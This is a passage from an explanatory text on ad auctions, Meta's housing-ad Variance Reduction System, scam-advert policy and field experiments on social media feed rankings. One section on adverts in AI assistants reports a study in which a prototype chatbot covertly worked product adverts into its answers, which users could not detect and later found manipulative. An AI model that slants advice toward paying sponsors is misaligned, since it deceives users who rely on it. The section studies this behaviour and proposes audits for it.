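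Who bears the cost of balancing the audience depends on what the platform charges. In many auctions the winner pays the runner-up's bid. Under that rule, the employer originally pays 6 per impression and the rival pays 8. To balance the audience, the platform could multiply the employer's bid by 0.75 for men and 1.5 for women. The two adverts would then tie at 6 for men and 12 for women, and the platform could split the impressions evenly. The next table compares two ways of charging for them. Each advertiser's gain is the value of its impressions minus what it pays.

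| Arrangement | Employer's gain | Rival's gain | Platform's revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 2,000 | 4,000 | 14,000 | 20,000 |
| Balanced, advertisers pay the adjusted prices | −1,000 | 0 | 18,000 | 17,000 |
| Balanced, platform compensates both advertisers | 2,000 | 4,000 | 11,000 | 17,000 |

If advertisers pay the adjusted prices, the employer pays an average of 9 cents per impression instead of 6. With a fixed budget of 6,000 cents, it could afford only about 667 impressions. This would also hurt jobseekers, because fewer of them would see the advert.

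### Meta's Variance Reduction System

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that the company's algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics, such as race and sex, to decide which Facebook users saw housing adverts. The Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* records that a court approved a settlement six days later. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which gives its ad auction a second objective.

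The system tries to make the people who see a housing advert resemble its eligible audience, which consists of everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any advert on Meta in the past 30 days. For each group, Meta compares two shares:

eligible share = the group's share of all the adverts shown to the eligible audience in the past 30 days

delivery share = the group's share of this advert's impressions

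variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivery share|

This "variance" is roughly the fraction of impressions that would have to move between groups for delivery shares to match eligible shares, not the variance used in statistics. If women have an eligible share of 60% but a delivery share of 45%, the variance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15. A group that sees more adverts in general has a larger eligible share, so the target is not always an equal split.

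After an advert starts running, the VRS measures its variance at intervals. A machine-learning model receives the latest measurement and a numerical summary of the next potential viewer, and determines whether to raise or lower the bid for that person. It does this with a multiplier, similar to the prices that enforce a minimum exposure in rankings. The model does not receive the viewer's sex or race. To measure variance, Meta uses people's reported sex and estimates their race from their surname and ZIP code. It also adds random noise to protect their privacy.

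The settlement does not require every advert to be balanced. It sets a minimum for coverage, the share of housing adverts whose variance is within a limit. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by the consultancy that monitored the system, gives these results for May to August 2024:

| Groups compared | Variance limit | Coverage, 300 or more impressions (required) | Coverage, more than 1,000 impressions (required) |
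|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 93.7% (90.2%) | 95.1% (91.7%) |
| Sex | 5% | 86.3% (78.3%) | 89.0% (84.5%) |
| Estimated race | 10% | 83.8% (80.1%) | 85.5% (81.0%) |
| Estimated race | 5% | 64.0% (56.8%) | 68.8% (61.0%) |

Meta met every target. Its margin was smaller in late 2023, when Guidehouse measured 81.3% coverage on estimated race at the 10% limit, against the required 80.1%.

### Criticism of the VRS

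Guidehouse's calculations of coverage matched Meta's exactly, but they used data that Meta supplied. Meta also proposed Guidehouse as the monitor and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse noted that the added noise, the size of Meta's samples and the method of estimating race can affect the results, but concluded that none of them changed the verdict. Imana and colleagues object that Guidehouse ran no test adverts, had limited means to check the underlying figures and received no information about costs. AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit, had called for fully independent "adversarial audits" in 2023.

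Imana and colleagues also criticise the settlement for counting impressions rather than people. By that measure, showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. They recommend counting the different people each advert reaches.

Coverage also counts a small advert the same as a huge one. The researchers examined about 33,000 American political adverts, assuming that housing adverts vary in size in a similar way. If Meta left out the largest 19% of adverts, which the 81% target for estimated race would allow, 78.9% of all impressions would fall outside the system. The researchers do not claim that Meta does this. Separate targets for small and large advertisers would close the gap.

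To test the VRS itself, the researchers ran 36 pairs of adverts for products such as hair care, golf and university courses. They labelled one advert in each pair as a housing advert, which switches the VRS on. Each advert had a budget of $20, ran for 24 hours and targeted equal numbers of Black and white men and women from North Carolina's voter records.

In all 18 comparisons by race, variance was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it. Most comparisons by sex were within 5% even without it. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average audience of the adverts that used the VRS. This estimate probably makes the system look more accurate than it is, but it does not explain the consistent change in the racial mix.

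With the VRS on, the adverts reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. The researchers looked more closely at the hair-care advert, which normally went mostly to Black women. In four of its six comparisons, both groups saw it less often with the VRS on. Narrowing the gap between groups without either one gaining is known as levelling down.

Meta has voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit adverts, but it seems to have much less effect there. The hair-care advert's audience was 60–65% Black without the system, 43–44% when the advert was labelled as housing, and 55–60% when it was labelled as a job or credit advert. This test used only one advert, repeated three times. Meta does not have to meet the housing targets in these areas, so the system may allow larger differences.

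The researchers then tried a simpler method, splitting each $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. In the vast majority of comparisons, each group saw the adverts more often than under the VRS, and each person cost less to reach. Meta could therefore have made balanced delivery less expensive.

But splitting the budget equally does not guarantee an equal audience. In the earlier example, an employer that spent 3,000 cents on each sex would get 500 impressions to men, at 6 cents each, and 250 to women, at 12 cents each. Advertisers also seldom know the race of the people they target, and Meta does not let housing advertisers select by sex. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split the budgets for advertisers, using the estimates it already makes for the VRS.

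It is unclear whether Meta still uses the VRS. The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, updated a month before that date, still prohibits housing, job and financial advertisers from selecting people by sex or ZIP code, but it does not mention the VRS. These rules cannot prevent the skew in the example, because the employer did not select by sex.

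### Scam adverts and the revenue limit

For scam adverts, Meta reportedly started by limiting the cost, whereas the settlement on housing adverts set a standard of fairness and left Meta to deal with the cost. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described internal documents on scam adverts in November 2025, in an article that appears on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to one document, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The limit also covered revenue lost by blocking honest advertisers by mistake.

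Meta replied that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. But the manager in charge had written, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

The $135 million limit was small compared with the problem. Another document estimated that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam adverts with a higher legal risk. The limit would have covered the removal of about 4% of these adverts if their spaces had stayed empty. It would allow more removals in an auction, because the next advertiser takes the space and pays something for it.

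According to the documents, Meta banned advertisers only if its software was at least 95% certain that they were committing fraud. Suspected scammers below that threshold had to make "penalty bids", which meant paying more to win an auction. Suppose a suspected scammer bids 10 and an honest shop bids 8. If Meta halves the scammer's bid for ranking purposes, the shop wins. If Meta reduces it by only 10%, the scammer still wins with 9, and the lowest bid that would have won rises from 8 to about 8.9. A penalty large enough to change the winner protects users, but a smaller one can leave the scam in place and earn Meta more money.

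Meta said that scam reports fell and revenue was slightly lower in its tests of penalty bids. It also said it had reduced user reports of scam adverts by 58% over 18 months. The company had projected that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue would come from scams and banned goods, but later called this estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". Internally, it aimed to cut this share to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027.

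A second Reuters investigation, in December 2025, reported that enforcement by a special team had cut banned adverts' share of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. Meta said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

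In response to the first Reuters article, two US senators urged federal consumer protection and securities regulators to investigate. Several lawsuits over scam adverts are also in progress. MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) reports that in one of them, the Consumer Federation of America disputes Meta's claim to immunity under Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for what users post. According to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026), Meta argues that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content away from users.

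Meta has won some of the early decisions. Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed two proposed class actions over adverts for fraudulent investment schemes, which had allegedly cost investors nearly $30 million. The judge followed a recent ruling that federal securities law bars such claims. These cases concern compensation for victims, so even if the victims won, a court might not specify how much revenue Meta must give up to prevent scams.

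### Auctions with fairness constraints

Researchers have designed auctions that take fairness into account from the start. In *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (2019), Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi look for the auction that earns the most revenue while keeping each advert's audience within set proportions. Their solution adds a bonus or penalty to each advertiser's score for each group of users. In the job example, a bonus of 4 for women and a penalty of 2 for men would produce the same ties as the multipliers.

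The payment rule gives advertisers a reason to bid honestly. Each winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. For the employer this is 8 for women, because 8 + 4 = 12, and 8 for men, because 8 − 2 = 6. The employer therefore never pays more than it bid, and cannot gain by understating what an impression is worth. When it had to pay the adjusted price of 12 for an impression it valued at 8, it had good reason to lower its bid or leave.

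The platform's revenue in the example would be 17,000, up from 14,000 before balancing. It rises because the bonus makes the job advert a stronger competitor for women's attention, so the rival has to pay 12 instead of 8. If a platform already set its prices to earn as much as possible, an extra constraint could only lower its expected revenue. When Celis and colleagues tested their auction on advertising data from Yahoo, the loss of revenue was minor. But the test used past bids, so it could not measure how advertisers would respond to the new rules. Imana and colleagues cite other research which found that fairness constraints can discourage advertisers from taking part.

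The bonuses also require the platform to know or estimate each user's group. Chawla and Jagadeesan avoid this in *Individual fairness in advertising auctions through inverse proportionality* (2022) by requiring that users who attract similar bids have similar chances of seeing each advert. An ordinary auction fails this requirement because a tiny change in one bid can switch every impression from one advert to another.

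With only two advertisers, a simple way to smooth out the switch is to divide impressions in proportion to the bids. The job advert would get 8 ÷ 14 of the men's impressions and 8 ÷ 20 of the women's, or about 571 and 400. The impressions would be worth 17,543 in total, slightly more than with an even split. The platform would not need to know anyone's sex to give women a substantial chance of seeing the advert, but men would still see it more often. This method therefore suits a mandate to avoid abrupt exclusion better than a mandate for equal shares.

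Neither design by itself prevents levelling down. In simulations for *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery* (2024), Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues found that fairness rules can reduce access for everyone unless the platform must also keep total impressions from falling. Imana and colleagues recommend adding that condition to the VRS, or changing how Meta sets prices so that the company shares the cost. They also suggest letting users switch off relevance predictions for housing, job and credit adverts, which would address skew caused by predictions but not by rival bids.

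### Adverts in AI assistants

Companies have started to sell adverts in AI assistants, where an advertiser could influence the answer as well as appear beside it. Microsoft introduced adverts in its Bing chatbot in 2023. OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid one. It said that adverts would be labelled and separate from the answers, and that they would not influence the answers or appear near sensitive subjects such as health or politics. Anthropic announced the same month that its assistant, Claude, would remain free of adverts. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its assistant to choose adverts elsewhere on its services.

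Keeping adverts separate from the assistant's recommendations preserves a distinction that search engine users already know. If someone asks for a cheap, reliable printer, the assistant can recommend the best one and show a sponsored printer underneath. If payment affected the recommendation itself, the company would have to add a term to the auction formula for how well the answer served the user, and decide how much advertising money could make up for worse advice.

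Users may not notice when an answer serves the advertiser. Tang, Sun and colleagues tested this in *GenAI Advertising* (2024) with a chatbot that worked personalised product adverts into its answers. They randomly assigned 179 people to a version with no adverts, labelled adverts or unlabelled adverts. Participants had difficulty detecting the adverts and rated answers with unlabelled ones more highly. When the researchers revealed the adverts, participants found them manipulative and intrusive. The experiment used a research prototype, so it does not show that commercial assistants bias their answers.

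It does show that a company cannot rely on satisfaction ratings to check whether adverts are distorting its assistant's advice. A better test would adapt the paired adverts from the Facebook audits. An auditor could ask the same question many times with and without a sponsor and then compare how often the assistant recommends the sponsor's product, at what price, and whether it still mentions cheaper alternatives.

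## Testing redesigned feeds in field experiments

Testing whether a new feed changes the people who read it takes weeks or months, whereas an auditor can check in an afternoon whether sponsors change an assistant's answers. To run the test, a platform has to give the new ranking to some people, keep the old one for others, and measure both groups on every objective that matters.

### Designing a test with several outcomes

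If the news app let readers choose between its present feed and a new one, those who switched might differ from the rest in age, politics or patience. Assigning readers to a feed at random makes the two groups alike on average, so any later difference between them comes from either the feed or chance.

The smaller the expected effect, the more people the test needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, a common rule of thumb is

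people per group = 16 / (effect in standard deviations)²

Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations therefore requires 1,600 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.03 requires about 17,800. Surveying the same people before and after the change reduces these numbers. If their two answers correlate at 0.9, the variance of the difference between them is a fifth of the variance of a single answer, and about 3,600 people per group are enough to detect an effect of 0.03.

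Measuring many outcomes also makes false positives more likely. If a ranking had no effect and researchers tested ten independent outcomes at the 5% level, they would have a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one "significant" result. Researchers therefore preregister a trial, which means publishing their outcomes and methods of analysis before it starts, so that they cannot pick the most flattering results afterwards. They can also demand stronger evidence for each outcome, for example with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of outcomes and so sets a threshold of 0.5% for each of ten.

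The team should also decide in advance how large a loss it would accept on each objective. Suppose the news app's team will launch a new policy only if worthwhile sessions fall by no more than one point. In the test, they fall by 0.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 1.3 to a rise of 0.5. The fall is not statistically significant, but the team should not launch the policy on this evidence, because a loss of more than one point is still plausible.

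The test also has to last long enough for the novelty to wear off. Industry experience suggests that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

Researchers should report gains and losses together, because a toxicity filter that looks successful when they measure only toxicity may also worsen users' mental health. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) studied 664 people who used Facebook, X and Reddit on desktop computers, and hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression in this group rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar share of posts at random had no such effect. People with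 the filter also became lonelier, perhaps because it removed posts by friends and political allies.

### Who can run a test

Only a platform can test a ranking on every device, draw on all its posts and measure the effect on revenue. But it also decides which tests to run and whether to publish the results, so researchers have found ways to work without its help.

| Method | What researchers can change | Main limits |
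|---|---|---|
| Experiment with the platform | Anything the company agrees to | The company controls access and may change other parts of the system during the test |
| Paying users to change a setting | Which of the platform's existing feeds people use | No new rankings, and some people switch back |
| Browser extension | The order of posts, and which posts people see | Desktop only, slower loading, and no access to the platform's full stock of posts |
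| Open network | The whole feed | Fewer users, who may be unlike those of larger platforms |

A browser extension intercepts the platform's posts before they appear on screen and sends them to the researchers' server, which returns them in a new order. On an open network such as Bluesky, anyone can supply a feed. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) suggests also using such networks to test interfaces, since developers have already built alternative apps for Bluesky.

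### Turning ranking off and on

The largest published tests come from the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta. In one, with about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, the researchers gave a randomly chosen minority chronological feeds for three months and kept the rest on the normal ranking. In others, they removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources, or removed political adverts. None of these changes had a detectable effect on affective polarization, although people with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms.

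Critics dispute how far the chronological test represents Facebook's normal ranking. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* points out that Facebook made emergency changes after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes reduced misinformation in the algorithmic feed, so for part of the trial the researchers compared chronological order with an unusual version of the algorithm.

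Another possible explanation for the null results is that switching a ranking off does not undo its earlier effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested switches in both directions. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to use that feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76% had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment.

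Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also made opinions on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, people who switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching the other way had no significant effect on political opinions. Neither switch significantly changed affective polarization.

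The algorithm showed people more conservative posts and fewer from traditional news media. Some users began following conservative activists and kept following them after returning to the chronological feed. A platform that tests only the removal of its algorithm could therefore miss a lasting effect.

### Moving hostile posts

Chronological order changes many things about a feed at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reranked only one kind of content in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, which *Science* published in November 2025. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts on X that expressed several kinds of partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes. Such posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

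The trial took place during the 2024 presidential campaign and lasted ten days, the first three without any changes. It consisted of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. The extension moved hostile posts down in one experiment, with 727 people, and added more of them in the other, with 529. The figures below are from the preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024):

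| Difference from the control group | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party after the trial (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans. The confidence interval for the rise in warmth runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be negligible or twice as large as the estimate. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey.

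The preprint found no significant change in engagement. ScienceBlog, describing the published version, reports that people whose feeds had fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts. They engaged at a slightly higher rate with the posts they saw, however, according to the same article.

William Brady of Northwestern University and his colleagues built their own feeds on Bluesky and randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three for the eight weeks around the 2024 election (Northwestern University, *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*). One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest first. The third, called "diversified extremity", moved down posts by extremely active users and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

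The engagement feed increased political content and moral outrage, compared with chronological order, by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. The diversified feed showed less toxic content than the engagement feed, and its users enjoyed Bluesky more after the election. The engagement feed did not significantly change how often people posted, liked or shared.

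*Nature* reviewed the plan before the trial. In the *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected that the trial was designed to detect effects on attitudes of 0.1 standard deviations, while researchers in this field usually find much smaller ones. Another doubted that results from a small network would apply to larger ones. Bluesky's users also lean left. The evidence that ranking changed what people saw is therefore stronger than the evidence on how it affected their attitudes.

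### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray's team wanted to compare several new rankings over a longer period. They held a competition in which academic judges assessed proposals from other researchers. The team chose three entries and added two rankings of their own. A browser extension applied the five rankings to Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025.

| Ranker | What it did |
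|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that contradicted political stereotypes, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California |
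| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics, up to 15% of the feed |

The analysis covers 9,386 people. The team assigned about two-sevenths of participants to a control group, which kept each platform's own ranking, and about a seventh to each ranker. Each participant had the same ranker on all three platforms. Posts for all participants, including the control group, passed through the researchers' server so that loading delays would not distort the comparison.

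The next table shows the results, with those significant at the 5% level in bold. Polarization and experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes per day. The polarization index combines how warmly people feel towards each party with how comfortable they are having friends from each. The experience index is based on whether people said they had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world.

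| Ranker | Polarization | Experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
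| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as reported | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | **−0.37** | **+0.32** | **−0.20** |

On average, the rankers narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The gap had averaged about 40 points. Affective polarization in the US has risen by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so the change would reverse about two and a half years of that increase. But the 1.5-point change was not significant at the 5% level. Only the full index, which includes the questions about friends, reached that level.

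Participants felt slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, although neither change was significant by itself. Of the two most effective rankers, one reordered existing posts and the other added news. The trial was too small to establish that these two were better than the other three.

Well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other side and support for partisan violence did not change significantly overall. Trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points out of 100. News knowledge fell by 0.147 standard deviations among participants who were not Democrats. This was one of many subgroup comparisons, so it could be a chance result, but a platform should check it before launching such a feed.

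The decline in experience came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news and challenges to people's beliefs can be unpleasant, and that some new posts may have displaced ones people valued.

### Are platforms on the Pareto frontier?

If X's feed were on the Pareto frontier between social benefit and profit, no change could reduce polarization without reducing profit. Stray and colleagues found less polarization and more time spent on X when they tested redesigned feeds. They conclude that we cannot assume that every platform is on the frontier. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* repeats this point.

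The best evidence that a platform could be off the frontier, meaning it could reduce polarization and increase use at the same time, comes from a trial of a ranker that moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down. The ranker reduced polarization and had no significant effect on the experience users reported. Users spent 29 more seconds a day on X, but 22 fewer on Facebook and 13 fewer on Reddit. Because each person used the same ranker on all three platforms, we can't tell from the trial how much of the fall in polarization came from X. A platform could be off the frontier only if changes to its own feed both reduced polarization and increased the time people spent there.

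The average for time on X is also less general than it appears, because it probably reflects only the two Uprank rankers, which started first. All three time figures in the last row of the table are almost identical to those for these two rankers combined. The other three rankers started about a month later, and the statistical model compares people with the same start date. A simple average of all five effects on X would be a gain of 0.13 minutes, or about eight seconds. Piccardi and colleagues, by contrast, reported that participants spent less time on X when it showed them fewer hostile posts.

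The extension recorded only desktop use, so participants' measured time on X averaged only about three minutes a day. Someone who spent 20 more seconds on X at a desktop computer might have spent 20 fewer on a phone. Most people use social media mainly on phones, where both the rankings and their effects could differ.

Many people also dropped out. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed the first survey, and 3,739 answered the last one. Dropout rates were similar in every group, so dropout probably did not cause the differences between them. But those who remained may have been unusually tolerant of a changed feed, and 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

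Only three of the ten main outcomes changed significantly, and Stray and colleagues do not report correcting for the number of tests. The pooled fall in polarization has a p-value of about 0.02, meaning that chance alone would produce a change at least this large about 2% of the time. That is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.005 for ten tests, which the decline in experience would meet. But Bonferroni is a strict correction, and all five rankers moved polarization in the same direction, which makes a real but small effect more likely.

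Even a reliable increase in time spent might not increase profit. The extension left adverts in place, and the researchers did not measure how many people saw or clicked on them, or what advertisers paid. If users' reported experience counts as a third objective, the average result is no longer an improvement on every objective.

X could therefore plausibly reduce polarization without harming its business, but the trial does not prove it. To find out, X could test the most promising ranker for several months, on phones as well as computers, and publish its effects on advertising revenue and on how many users stay.

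### Why the findings differ

The trials changed feeds in different ways. Piccardi and colleagues removed almost all posts of a kind they expected to increase hostility. Meta's chronological feed reduced uncivil content on Facebook but increased political content and material from untrustworthy sources, so the effects of these changes may have partly cancelled each other out. The Challenge's rankers favoured constructive posts or news, an approach the Meta studies did not test.

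Past exposure also matters. Gauthier and colleagues found that people keep following the same accounts after they leave an algorithmic feed. The experiments also took place on different platforms and at different times, from Facebook in 2020 to X after Elon Musk bought it.

The size of the trials may explain some of the disagreement. Gauthier and colleagues describe their null results on polarization as precise, but only 1,206 of their participants started on the chronological feed. By the rule of thumb above, splitting them into two groups of about 600 would make each group too small to detect an effect of 0.03 standard deviations reliably, even with surveys before and after.

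The positive results are also less alike than they seem, and agree more on the direction of the effect than on its size. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5-point change with Piccardi's 2.1 points and see the beginnings of a replicable finding. However, Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party, whereas the 1.5 points also include cooler feelings towards people's own party.

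### When everyone's feed changes

All these trials changed the feeds of a tiny share of users, who continued to read posts by people whose feeds had not changed. Suppose a new ranking makes its users write 10% fewer hostile posts. The total number of hostile posts falls by about 0.1% if 1% of users have the ranking, but by 10% if everyone has it. With everyone on the new ranking, people also see less hostility because others write fewer hostile posts.

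Stray and colleagues therefore expect a full launch to reduce polarization more than their trial did. They also expect journalists, politicians and other creators to post more constructively if the ranking rewards it. But creators could instead imitate whatever the classifier rewards, for example by adding a polite opening to an attack. A trial of this size could not show which response would be more common, because creators had no reason to adapt to a few thousand readers.

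A platform could measure more of people's influence on each other by changing the feed for whole countries or communities chosen at random, since people mostly interact within such groups. The results would be less precise, since a test in 40 communities has only 40 units to compare, however many people live in them.

None of these trials measured publishers' income or advertisers' sales. If every feed used Add News, its 95 outlets could gain a huge audience, partly at the expense of outlets not on the list. In a simulation of a chronological feed, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) found that engagement fell on average but spread more evenly across the accounts people already followed. A real platform would need to find out whether the accounts that lost attention posted less or left.

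### Is reducing polarization a legitimate aim?

Academics chose the Challenge's aims, and Google's Jigsaw unit partly funded the two Uprank rankers. Participants agreed to "small changes" in what they saw, for a study whose stated purpose was to understand social media's effects and improve users' experience. That may be enough for an experiment, but it would not give a platform a mandate to change the political feelings of millions of people.

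The aim is also open to dispute. Anger can be a reasonable response to injustice, and a ranking that demotes moral outrage could hide residents' complaints about polluted water along with partisan abuse. The polarization index also improves when people like their own party less, which many of them would not consider a benefit. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars find little evidence linking affective polarization to support for political violence or undemocratic behaviour.

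They reply that they want to make conflict constructive, without eliminating it or forcing people to agree. Leaving the feed alone is not neutral either, because Gauthier and colleagues found that X's existing algorithm had already shifted political opinions, which no public process had authorised.

Brady gives a different defence of the diversified feed in Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling*, saying that it involves no "top-down decision about content itself" and only makes users' voices more equal. This is a reasonable defence of moving down posts by extremely active users, but not of making toxic posts rarer and constructive ones more common, which requires someone to define "toxic" and "constructive". One of *Nature*'s reviewers thought the planned version would be better described as a feed "intended to be depolarizing".

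There is also disagreement about how much a feed can achieve. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, call it a misperception that social media is a primary cause of polarization. Ceren Budak also helped to design the Challenge, which is compatible with this view because a feed can slightly reduce a problem that it did not mainly cause. But a small benefit makes losses on other objectives harder to justify. For Add News, for example, a representative panel could decide whether a fall of 0.044 standard deviations in polarization is worth a decline of 0.068 in people's experience.

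## What platforms and broadcasters have put into operation

The systems that companies and broadcasters have built for themselves are better evidence than research trials of what an organization can keep running. A trial can show that a different ranking is possible, but a company then has to pay for it, maintain it and justify it to managers long after the researchers have left.

### Ranking by predicted survey answers

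Many platforms now predict how users would answer a survey and add the prediction to the ranking score. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes in unusual detail how Meta did this to improve retention when recommending videos on a large social media platform. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the team asked users in 18 countries how likely they were to return "to view more posts like this". The question appeared immediately after randomly chosen videos, including ones users had skipped, and drew 63,708 answers on a five-point scale. Separate surveys asked whether a video matched the user's interests and whether it was worth their time.

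The researchers then added each answer to a model that used people's past behaviour to predict whether they would watch videos again the next day.

| Information used | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Behaviour and likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Behaviour and "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
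| Behaviour and match with interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. "Worth your time" did worse because Meta was looking for the answer that best predicted another visit, but it may still be the better guide to what people value.

Most users never answer a survey, so the team trained a simple model to estimate p, the probability that a given user would answer "likely" or "very likely" about a given video. The system adjusts its ordinary score only when the estimate is fairly high or fairly low:

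- if p is above 0.76, new score = old score + α
- if p is below 0.38, new score = old score − β × (0.38 − p)

Suppose a video has an ordinary score of 1, and engineers set α to 0.05 and β to 0.5. The score rises to 1.05 if p is 0.8, stays at 1 if p is 0.6, and falls to 0.91 if p is 0.2. Meta set the upper threshold so that 80% of promotions would be correct by the survey's standard. It set the lower one so that 60% of demotions would be correct, which means about four in ten would be mistakes.

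The team tested the new ranking on live users for 14 days. These are some of the changes, with 95% margins of error:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 ± 0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169 ± 0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188 ± 0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36 ± 0.11 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6 ± 1.3 |

The paper labels these figures both as percentage changes and as percentage points. The first label is more plausible because a number of sessions is not a percentage. It would mean about three extra sessions for every 10,000, a tiny gain compared with the five points in the earlier table. The gain is smaller partly because the first test used people's actual answers, while the live system had to predict them, largely from behaviour.

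The fall in complaints is much larger and more convincing, although some of it was predictable because the model's inputs include earlier negative feedback. Bakhshi and colleagues conclude that ranking by users' intentions can resolve trade-offs between growth and responsibility. However, their table lists only statistically significant changes. They also acknowledge that a two-week test cannot establish longer-term value, and they publish no later results.

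### What companies know but seldom publish

Much of the industry's experience with ranking on signals other than engagement is secret. To make some of it public, researchers held an eight-hour workshop with current staff from seven platforms and former staff from an eighth. The participants agreed on about 20 propositions, then looked for public evidence for each, including company blog posts and the internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen leaked in 2021. Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, interviewed two of the organisers, Ravi Iyer, who had worked at Meta for about four and a half years, and Jonathan Stray.

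According to Stray, no large platform has ranked by engagement alone since about 2014 or 2015. YouTube predicts whether people would call a video sensationalistic or authoritative, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge and advice. Iyer added that engagement terms still dominate the ranking formulas.

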